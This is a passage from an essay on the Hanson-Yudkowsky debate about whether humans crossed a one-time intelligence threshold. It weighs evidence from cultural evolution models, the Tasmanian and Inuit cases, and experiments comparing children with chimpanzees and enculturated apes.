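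Yudkowsky's main historical objection is based on the printing press. People had been talking and writing for thousands of years before it. If crossing the threshold had already brought most of the gain, a better way of copying books should have made only a modest difference. He thinks the press and the industrial revolution after it brought larger gains than speech or writing had. Trade, population and the use of coal also grew in the roughly three centuries between Gutenberg's press and the first factories, so printing can't explain all of the gains. Still, it is hard to conclude from the last 500 years that most of the benefit of sharing knowledge came at the start.

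Hanson's own account of history also makes a strict one-time threshold unlikely. In 2008 he suggested that farming began when people finally knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry needed networks of science-like specialists, which became possible only when the economy reached a critical scale and density. These further thresholds in the growth of knowledge came long after the first, and he expected another. He argued against Yudkowsky that latecomers to farming and industry had shared in the gains, and he expected the same with AI, so his argument did not require the big gains to be over.

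### Are there any large steps left?

Magnus Vinding defends that stronger claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by two "zero-to-one" steps that cannot be repeated: acquiring symbolic concepts and acquiring technology that builds on earlier technology. Physics illustrates the first step, since chimpanzees have none and people can use it to predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A cleverer mind could refine those predictions, but it couldn't repeat the move from no physics to some.

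Vinding also observes that both steps happened gradually, mostly between early humans and people today. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn science as we do, but nobody could teach it to them.

His essay is persuasive on whether people could understand a future AI. Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the warning that such an AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, which is not true of people. We can already work out some of the physical limits on any future computer, however clever its designer.

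But a player can understand an opponent and still be unable to keep up with it, as Vinding's own example of chess shows. On the usual rating scale, a beginner has about 300 points, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates of around 3,600 for the best possible machine, which puts the best human player much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. He grants that chess is only one game, but takes this as a sign that the range of human ability is wide and the room above it may be modest. Yet with a gap of 700 points, the world's best player would lose nearly every game to the perfect machine, scoring fewer than two points in a hundred games, despite having all the concepts that chess requires.

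The argument also doesn't show that future steps must be small. Any important advance can be described as going from zero to one, including the first writing and the first computer. Before each of these, someone could have said that the fundamental step had already happened.

Yudkowsky considered a related argument from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), in which minds that reach the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. The idea resembles the result in the theory of computation that any machine able to imitate a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. An immortal person with endless paper could likewise simulate John von Neumann by hand, but might still not understand linear algebra, even while the simulated von Neumann was using it. Many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed, which suggests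 to Yudkowsky that human generality has limits. A mind that could rewrite its own code to suit each new problem would have fewer limits.

The economist thinks the best remaining argument for a limit is that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine. He does not regard this as strong evidence, and one reason not to is that we probably wouldn't have imagined a technology that was beyond our grasp.

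### How far over the threshold are we?

Yudkowsky's final answer was that all gains are one-time gains in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet they keep coming. He was quite willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed thresholds. He was less willing to believe that such a young species was already 99% of the way over one, when it might be 10% or 0.03%. He was also extremely sceptical that no big thresholds lay ahead, because software could expand onto new hardware, rewrite its own code, and carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, which people can't do.

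Yudkowsky's best evidence that humans are barely over the threshold is that we share thoughts badly. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he says that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, although together they have about as much brain. He thinks doubling the size of one brain adds far more than letting two brains talk to each other. In the 2013 report, he also cites Garry Kasparov's win in a chess match against "The World", a large team of people who voted on their moves.

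These examples are about several minds working on one problem at the same time. People are bad at that, and AIs might be much better. But culture has mostly worked by letting later people start from what earlier people found out, and words have passed on enough of that knowledge to take us from handaxes to rockets. Comparing four chimpanzees with one human is also unfair if the human has been to school. The comparison would test brains better if the human had grown up with no more culture than the chimpanzees.

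Yudkowsky concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time thresholds. The most telling support for his view that more such thresholds lie ahead may have come from Hanson, who described during the live debate what would happen if engineers could scan a person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. An almost correct model would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as the person did. Hanson compared this to an alien signal that is only noise until somebody cracks the code. If computing power were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could make many fast copies and gain a large lead. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

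## How does culture accumulate, and could it produce a leap by itself?

Researchers who study cultural evolution have tried to explain why culture might pass a threshold like Hanson's. They start by observing that people copy useful practices from one another and sometimes change or forget them. Knowledge accumulates when the gains outpace the losses, even if nobody plans the result or understands why it works.

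The hunting bow of the Central Inuit, in the Canadian Arctic, is an example of how culture can accumulate. The simplest way to make a powerful bow is to use a long piece of elastic wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how they got enough power from a short bow. The Inuit made it thin from front to back and wide near the centre, shaped it to curve backwards when unstrung, which stores more energy, and lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. Different bowmakers could have added these features one at a time, so no one person need have thought of them all.

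### Clever people without local knowledge

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed in search of the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Sea ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When the food ran short the crews set out on foot, and every man died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tins. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". Half a century later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

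Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone cannot explain how people live in so many habitats, since Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik and two years to work out how to live there. The comparison shows that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. It is weaker evidence of how the Netsilik acquired that knowledge, because sailors with tinned food had little reason to experiment until they were already weak. Amundsen's success also depended on having a brain that could learn what the Netsilik knew.

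The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a cleaner test, because they were experienced Arctic people in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the following decades found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, so they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered these tools and needed them, but for about forty years they could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

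People can also keep a practice going without knowing what it does. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, gives the example of cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from maize, and so prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why they added it, the cooks said it was their custom. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, successive groups of people in laboratory experiments can make a wheel roll faster and faster without learning the physics behind their improvements. Someone still has to notice that one wheel is faster than another, but that takes much less insight than designing a faster one.

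### How faithfully must people copy?

When people already copy a skill accurately, a small improvement in accuracy makes the skill last much longer. Suppose each learner has one teacher and copies the skill correctly with probability p. The chance that the skill is still intact after t copyings is p^t, and the first failure comes, on average, at copying number 1/(1 − p). The skill therefore lasts about 10 copyings if p is 90%, 20 if p is 95%, and 100 if p is 99%.

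Any such chain still breaks eventually. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) showed that if everyone learns from a single person, the share of the population with a skill is multiplied each generation by p, the chance that a learner picks up the skill from a teacher who has it. Very accurate copying is also rare. Even birdsong, which biologists regard as one of the most faithfully copied animal traditions, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation. But a learner who fails with one teacher may succeed with another. If each learner tries n people, and a share x of the older generation has the skill, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − px)^n. In a large population, the skill survives only if p × n is greater than one.

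The table applies these formulas. The last column shows the share of a large population that has the skill once the numbers have settled.

| Chance of copying correctly | Average copyings until one fails, with one teacher | Share with the skill, with two teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 0% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 56% |
| 80% | 5 | 94% |
| 90% | 10 | 99% |

If each learner has two teachers, raising the success rate of copying from 50% to 60% turns a skill that always dies out into one that more than half the population has. A third teacher would also save the skill, even if the success rate stayed at 50%. Enquist and colleagues suggest that a threshold like this may help explain why humans have so much more culture than other animals.

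A skill can persist without improving, as simple stone toolmaking seems to have done for over a million years. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a population that starts with two simple practices. At each of 5,000 steps, the population either invents a simple practice from scratch, combines two existing ones, modifies one or loses one. A higher rate of loss represents less faithful transmission, because badly copied practices disappear sooner. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of the steps, and it became far richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%.

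Lewis and Laland conclude that a modest increase in fidelity could have started cumulative culture without a major change in brain architecture. However, their threshold follows largely from how the simulation counts practices. Every step other than a loss adds a practice, so the number of practices can't grow if more than half of the steps are losses. If 40% are losses, it should grow by roughly 1,000 over the whole run. The simulation illustrates how sharply accumulation can change near the threshold, but not how close chimpanzees or early humans were to it. Lewis and Laland point out that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species. The increase may also have required a better brain, since they expect it to come from teaching, language and accurate imitation.

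Culture can accumulate without perfect copying. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), simulated learners who passed on their estimates with occasional errors improved over many generations almost as fast as learners who made none. *Beyond social learning* (2021) describes cognitive flexibility as just as critical to accumulation as faithful copying. Lewis and Laland compared two populations with the same 40% rate of loss, assuming that a richer culture changes faster. The number of practices levelled off where people mostly invented things from scratch, but grew exponentially where they mostly combined and refined what they had.

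### How many learners does a skill need?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reached a threshold by another route. In the model in Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, by an amount β, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

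−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the particular bell-like curve that Henrich chose for the learners' results. Average skill grows only if the population is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

For a difficult skill, with α eight times β, the critical population is about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners the average skill rises by 0.87β per generation, and with 800 it falls by 0.74β. For an easier skill, with α only five times β, 83 learners are enough, so a population of 800 would keep improving it. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its simple ones improve.

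The formula also suggests how population and brains might substitute for each other. If people became slightly better copyists, so that α fell from 8β to 7β, the critical population for the difficult skill would fall from 1,670 to about 620. A small change in the brain could therefore have the same effect as nearly tripling the population.

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia some 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. Bone tools disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones somewhat earlier. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians could learn a given skill from one another. He doubted that the climate explained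 the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place on similar food and had bows, fishing nets and sewn capes. The Fuegians had also kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and Henrich's use of it. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied its best performer. If everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents would slow the change without moving the threshold, but only if learners copy the best performer the rest of the time. Vaesen and colleagues also pointed out that people who are getting worse at making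 nets can practise more, trade, or accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler tool, which the explanation of Tasmania requires them to do.

The Tasmanian evidence is disputed. Henrich reported a suggestion that the ancient fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later review of the archaeology found that the lost bone tools were simple ones, and that Tasmanians went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. In an experiment reported in the same paper, paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could see one earlier plane, but not when they could see two or four, perhaps because the extra planes overloaded their memory. The improvement with one plane was only about as large as people achieved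 by practising alone.

Other experiments have supported Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, cites studies in which larger or partly connected groups accumulated more, and others in which teaching or language helped. Population size probably matters in some conditions, but the Tasmanian evidence is too uncertain to confirm the formula. The Polar Inuit are better evidence that a small population can lose useful knowledge, although they lost it because particular experts died.

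### Can culture enlarge the brain?

These models hold the brain constant, so they leave out gene-culture coevolution. Henrich gives cooking as an example. Once people had learned to cook, they could manage with shorter colons, smaller stomachs and weaker jaws. Their descendants evolved these traits and then could not easily go back to raw food. Similarly, he argues that learning to carry water and track animals let people run down prey over long distances, which favoured springy arches in the foot.

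Under the cultural brain hypothesis, as a population's knowledge grows, individuals who can learn and store more of it have more surviving children. Their larger brains help the population accumulate still more knowledge. Brain growth would then result partly from culture, not only from the better algorithms that Yudkowsky credits.

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a loop could work by simulating 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, for 200,000 generations, about as long as humans and chimpanzees have been apart. Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Brain size limits how much an individual can know, but a larger brain also raises the risk of dying before reproducing. For an individual with no knowledge, that risk is 25% at a brain size of 50 on the model's scale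 and 100% at a size of 100. Knowledge lowers the risk and lets the group support more members.

The researchers counted a culture as cumulative if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's typical knowledge alone. Most simulated species never developed such a culture. When everyone began as a social learner, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once learners acquired more than about 85% of what their teachers knew. Learners had to acquire nearly 100% if everyone began by learning alone, which is closer to the likely starting point. The researchers acknowledge that their setup was somewhat biased against social learning.

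In this simulation, the loop also required that knowledge improve survival substantially and that a few individuals not have nearly all the offspring. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because somebody had to discover the first things worth copying.

The results match some patterns in living animals. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and the amount of social learning was 0.72. Among real primates it is 0.69, or 0.36 after correcting for similarities between related species. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* mentions similar associations in whales and dolphins. These correlations can't show whether culture enlarged brains or larger brains made culture possible. The hypothesis is that both happened.

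A more serious limit is that Muthukrishna and colleagues fixed the fidelity of copying in advance for each run. They say fidelity depends on imitation, teaching, tolerance of others and an understanding of other minds, and they suspect it would rise if it were free to evolve. So the simulation explains how good copying could lead to large brains, but not how an ape became so good at copying. Someone who favours architecture could argue that the decisive change was in the brain and made this better copying possible. Some theorists of culture answer that children learn how to imitate, much as they learn to read, in which case fidelity could have improved without new genes.

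In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich calls the general difficulty a startup problem. Large brains are an advantage only when there is a lot to learn, but it takes large brains to produce that much knowledge. He speculates that our ancestors got around this by living on the ground. That would have freed their hands, let them watch others and find dropped tools, and exposed them to predators that forced them into larger groups. In 2023 he still held that an ecological shift had started the process "without any leading genetic modifications". This is the boldest form of the claim that culture could have set off the leap by itself, but it starts with an ape that already had capable hands and some skill at learning from others, and genetic changes to the brain follow soon afterwards.

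Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argued in 2010 that people survive by building mental models of how things work, which they use to invent traps, poisons and weapons suited to wherever they live. In his view, this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, each making the others more valuable. For example, a hunter who understands why a snare works has something useful to tell a companion, who can then learn it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain our success.

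The cases of the Polar Inuit and the maize cooks are evidence against any theory in which people simply reason out what they need. They are weaker evidence against Pinker's claim that reasoning and culture evolved together, because reasoning might supply many of the small improvements that culture then preserves. Separating the effects of reasoning and culture would require knowing what individual humans can do without help from culture. Psychologists have tried to measure this by comparing children with apes.

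### Do other animals accumulate culture?

Field researchers had identified 39 traditions in wild chimpanzees by the end of the 1990s, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting. Boyd and colleagues thought that individual animals could invent such behaviors themselves, or at least that each tradition combined only a few such inventions. In 2011 they knew of no convincing case in which animals had gradually built up something too complex for any one of them to learn alone.

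Two experiments have since weakened part of that contrast. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

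Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) found much the same with insects, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Their bees had to push one tab aside before they could push a second and reach a drop of sugar water. Untrained colonies failed even when given up to 24 days. The researchers trained demonstrators by temporarily rewarding the first step as well. Five of the 15 bees that then foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence, without ever getting a reward for the first step.

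So chimpanzees and even bumblebees can learn from others what they apparently can't invent. But people supplied the invention in both experiments, and neither tested whether the animals would improve it. Pigeons come closer to showing such improvement. When an experienced bird flies with a naive one, and the naive bird later leads another, routes become more direct over successive pairings. It is unclear whether this counts as cumulative culture, since *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the effect with simulated birds that had no sophisticated communication or thought. The improvement is also limited, because no route can be shorter than a straight line.

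In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) argue that other animals accumulate some culture but soon stop, whereas human culture can apparently keep growing without limit. They attribute this difference to our ability to hold in mind long sequences of actions, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones. If they are right, beginning to accumulate culture did not set us apart, and better copying alone would not have been enough, because something about the human mind also had to keep accumulation from stalling.

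### Why was technology slow for so long?

Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) looked for the start of cumulative culture in 3.3 million years of stone tools. They counted the distinct steps needed to make each kind of tool and compared the totals with what apes and untrained people can manage, which was at most six steps. Toolmakers stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago and exceeded it only slightly for the next 1.2 million years. After about 600,000 years ago, some tools took as many as 18 steps.

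Richerson has questioned this sort of cut-off. Speaking to Walker in *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, he asked why a study had required more than six steps and not more than two. The answer affects the cultural brain hypothesis, because if cumulative culture began only 600,000 years ago, and not well over a million as Henrich holds, it came too late to explain why *Homo erectus* already had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Simple social learning could still have favoured larger brains before then, and people may have accumulated skills in wood, hide or plant foods that left no trace. But the stone tools provide little evidence that the hypothesis explains the earlier growth.

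Long periods of little change fit a cultural explanation better after brains had reached modern size, because accumulation can be very slow at first. If people make new techniques mainly by combining old ones, a population with ten techniques has 45 pairs to try, and one with a hundred has 4,950. Progress would then be almost flat at first and much faster later, even if nobody became cleverer. Small, scattered groups would also have kept losing techniques. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) notes growing evidence that technology builds up gradually between sudden cascades of invention and drastic losses.

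This explanation is hard to refute because it can fit almost any delay. The obvious test is to compare it with population size, but estimates for the distant past are poor, and Vaesen and colleagues reject the link between population growth and the richer toolkits of roughly the last 50,000 years. Stone tools also can't rule out a late change in brain organisation.

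## Are individual humans smarter than chimpanzees once culture is set aside?

Hanson claims that a human without culture would be little better than a chimpanzee. If he is right, people who have absorbed little culture should score about as well as apes on most problems and pull ahead mainly at learning from others. On Yudkowsky's account, humans should be ahead on almost every kind of problem before anyone has taught them much.

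Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson expects an ape brought up by people to learn a great deal of human knowledge, because both think chimpanzees lack more than access to it. Yudkowsky thinks the ape has the wrong brain. Hanson thinks it copies too clumsily, so on his account it should learn much more once people find a way around that.

It would be unethical to raise a child without culture to find out, so psychologists have tested children too young to have absorbed much of it. They have also studied the few apes raised in human culture and the few people deprived of much of it.

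### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each individual spent three to five hours on the tasks.

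Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while its hiding place moved, or using a noise to work out where the reward was. The other six were social. In one, a person demonstrated how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. In others, the child or ape had to follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was repeatedly trying and failing to do.

The children were ahead only in the social domain. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin in both domains.

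| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

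Herrmann and her colleagues took this as strong support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding what they are thinking. These skills appear early in childhood. Children use them to absorb what their group knows, and most of the other abilities that set adult humans apart develop from there. The researchers predicted that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, though they had no such child to test.

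The hypothesis partly agrees with each side of the AI debate. It holds that most adult ability comes from culture, as Hanson does, but that an evolved change in the mind came first.

The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The social score weights three scales equally, and one of them, learning from a demonstration, is a single task with three trials. That task accounts for about two thirds of the chimpanzees' deficit. Without it, the children would average 68% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees 49%, which is still a clear gap but about half as wide.

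The tie on the physical tasks is also fragile. Chimpanzees did far better at using a stick, a task with one trial, while children did better on the other three tests of cause and effect. Without the stick task, the children lead by about 73% to 67%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge the pattern and allow that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one special case. That would be closer to a general improvement in thinking.

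### Are toddlers a fair stand-in for humans without culture?

A child of two and a half has years of brain development ahead, whereas most of the chimpanzees were well past infancy and many were adults. If toddlers already match them on physical problems, humans may well pull ahead later for reasons unrelated to culture. Testing older children would not separate the effects of brain development from those of culture, because by the time a child's brain is mature, the child has spent many years absorbing culture. Wobber (2014) compared how the abilities develop in children and apes, and found that they differed more in the social domain than in the physical one, with some social skills emerging especially early in humans. This fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis for the first years of life, but leaves open what a ten-year-old could do without culture.

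The children had also been using language for about a year. Some of their advantage on the social tasks could come from that year of practice at attending to what adults mean. Language may have helped them on the physical tasks too, in which case toddlers without language might have scored below the chimpanzees on those tasks.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to how researchers compare apes with children. They examined nine direct comparisons, including Herrmann's, and found that only the apes were in cages in all nine. The children had grown up in homes where people routinely pointed at things and handed them over, while most of the apes had not. The researchers in those studies mainly recruited children through advertisements and used whichever apes were available.

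Small differences of this kind can greatly affect results. In one study, about half of the infants pointed at toys less than two metres away without first moving closer. None of ten apes did the same with food six metres away, and the researchers inferred that the apes lacked a uniquely human sense of common ground. When Leavens and his colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the infants' distance, about half of them gestured without moving closer.

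Upbringing matters too. In an earlier test of whether apes could use a pointing finger to find a hidden object, the apes as a group did worse than children. But two that had grown up in human surroundings, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children. In *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011) criticized the 2007 battery for not controlling for rearing.

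Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. The sanctuary apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers, and they were bolder with new people and objects than the children were. Losing a mother also doesn't seem to explain the apes' low social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared young orphans with apes raised by their mothers. The two groups did equally well on social tasks, though the mother-reared apes did better on physical ones. But neither group had the daily practice with human gestures that a toddler gets, so this answers only part of the criticism. The battery probably exaggerates the social gap, but nobody has measured well by how much.

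The physical scores have a different problem, which is that the tests may barely distinguish monkeys from apes. Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of the apes, although monkeys have much smaller brains than chimpanzees. If the tests do barely distinguish them, a tie between a chimpanzee and a toddler is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. Guessing may partly explain the similar scores, because it could earn points on nine of the ten physical tasks but on only two of the six social ones.

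### A puzzle that builds on itself

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, came closer to testing how a group builds on its own discoveries. They gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial then gave access to a grape. The children instead received stickers that got bigger and more attractive at each stage.

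Four groups of chimpanzees had a three-stage puzzle box for 30 hours each. One of the 33 animals reached the last stage, and four more reached the second. When the researchers trained a chimpanzee to solve the whole box and returned her to her group, the others improved little. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours, while 15 of 35 children reached it in two and a half hours.

The children worked on the box together, telling each other which button to push, copying each other's moves and giving away stickers 215 times. Those who received more instruction and more gifts tended to get further, and all 15 who finished had some form of help. The chimpanzees and capuchins never handed over food voluntarily. Dean and colleagues also checked whether theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the easy reward explained the animals' failure, and found no support for any of these.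 They concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity together.

In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether children would be so easy-going if they were working for candy. She thought cumulative culture must be extremely rare in chimpanzees, but did not think the experiment showed that they lack it.

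Eight years later, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparison in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*. They gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes, with nobody to copy. Nine solved the last stage, and seven of those did it twice. Children alone were much more likely than children in groups to make no progress (19 against 8), but the difference in how many solved the last stage was small enough to be chance. Reindl and colleagues suspect that being in a group mainly encouraged children to try.

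This weakens the case for a social package and strengthens the case for individual ability. About a quarter of the children working alone did in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had done in 30 hours. These children still had the benefit of culture, since a four-year-old in England has seen plenty of buttons and dials, and an adult had told them there were three kinds of sticker to win. But that familiarity probably doesn't explain the entire difference, and Hanson's guess that a human without culture is barely better than a chimpanzee seems too low.

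### Ayumu and the numbers

One young chimpanzee is often cited as evidence in the other direction. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. They then showed five numerals in random places for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares. The chimpanzees had to touch the squares in numerical order, which random touching would achieve once in 120 tries.

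The shortest exposure was 210 milliseconds, too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students became less accurate as the exposure got shorter, but Ayumu, a chimpanzee who was about five when he began the memory tests, did not. He was right on about 79% of trials at 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average, so the result applies to young chimpanzees at most, and perhaps only to Ayumu.

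Ayumu had also had more practice than the students, having completed many sessions by then, while each student had a single session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched his accuracy. Matsuzawa still maintains in *Primate Memory* that no human, however practised, has equalled Ayumu's speed and accuracy in a version with nine numerals that disappear once the player touches the first, but this is a different task from the one on which the two people matched him.

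Ayumu's results are good evidence that a chimpanzee's memory for a brief display can be about as good as a human's. They are hard to reconcile with a theory that the human brain is better at everything. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require that theory, because one mind could be far more capable than another and still be no better at remembering positions on a screen for a short time.

Some researchers think the important difference is memory for the order of events. The evidence came mostly from comparing animals with human adults, who have learned to count, read and play music. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* argues that culture transforms such skills, and reports that both humans and chimpanzees find sequences easier to tell apart when the events make causal sense.

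Many findings in this field come from only one or two animals. *EVApeCognition* gathers 262 datasets from 150 publications by one research centre in Leipzig. The datasets cover 81 apes, 78 of which took part in more than one study. They should help researchers tell whether the apes that consistently do well are more intelligent or only more practised. They include no human children, so they cannot be used to measure the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

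### Apes with access to human culture

A more direct way to separate brain from culture is to give an ape a human upbringing. Researchers call such apes "enculturated", a term that *What's Special about Human Imitation* applies to anything from being raised as a foster child to formal language lessons. Some optimists have argued that a human home transforms an ape's mental development and gives it skills otherwise found only in people.

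In 1947 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes took an infant chimpanzee called Viki into their home in Florida and raised her much like a child. She learned to copy many actions on request. After years of coaching she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper. Her failure to learn more might mean only that chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so later researchers tried teaching signs instead.

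Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe in 1966. In just over four years she learned about 130 signs. She applied them to new examples as well as the ones in her lessons, and sometimes combined them. When she saw a swan she signed "water" and "bird", which might have been an invented name or two separate remarks. Her adopted son Loulis later learned about fifty signs from her and other chimpanzees, while people avoided signing in front of him. Chimpanzees can evidently pass on a human invention, but Loulis learned fewer signs than Washoe, and the group did not build a richer language.

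Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped to show that a chimpanzee could make sentences. His subject, Nim, learned about 125 signs in under four years and produced thousands of combinations, but they did not get longer over time. Children's sentences lengthen quickly after age two, while Nim's average stayed below two signs. His longest recorded sequence had sixteen signs, only five of them different, and amounted to a repeated request for an orange. When Terrace studied the films, he saw that Nim was often repeating what a teacher had just signed. Critics replied that dozens of changing teachers and a bare classroom were a poor substitute for a family.

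Kanzi, a bonobo, did best of all. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard, and the infant Kanzi learned the symbols by watching. At eight, he heard 660 spoken requests, many of them made odd so that he could not have heard them before. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl on the same test. He also responded correctly to some pairs of sentences that differed only in word order.

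Kanzi had more trouble with sentences that required him to group words. The linguist Robert Truswell reanalyzed the recorded requests to fetch or hand over two things at once. Kanzi got about one in five of these right and usually failed by dealing with only one of the objects, whereas the girl got about two in three right. Later researchers tested whether Kanzi would use the order of a sequence to interpret an ambiguous item, as people do when they listen to speech. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity* reports no evidence that he did. His own keyboard messages stayed short throughout his life.

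In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky called Kanzi probably the world's smartest chimpanzee and granted that apes raised among people pick up a "mysterious capacity for abstraction" that other apes lack. He concedes more to culture here than his argument about chimpanzee scientists suggests. If a human upbringing can give an ape some power of abstraction, part of the difference between an ordinary chimpanzee and a person comes from how each grew up.

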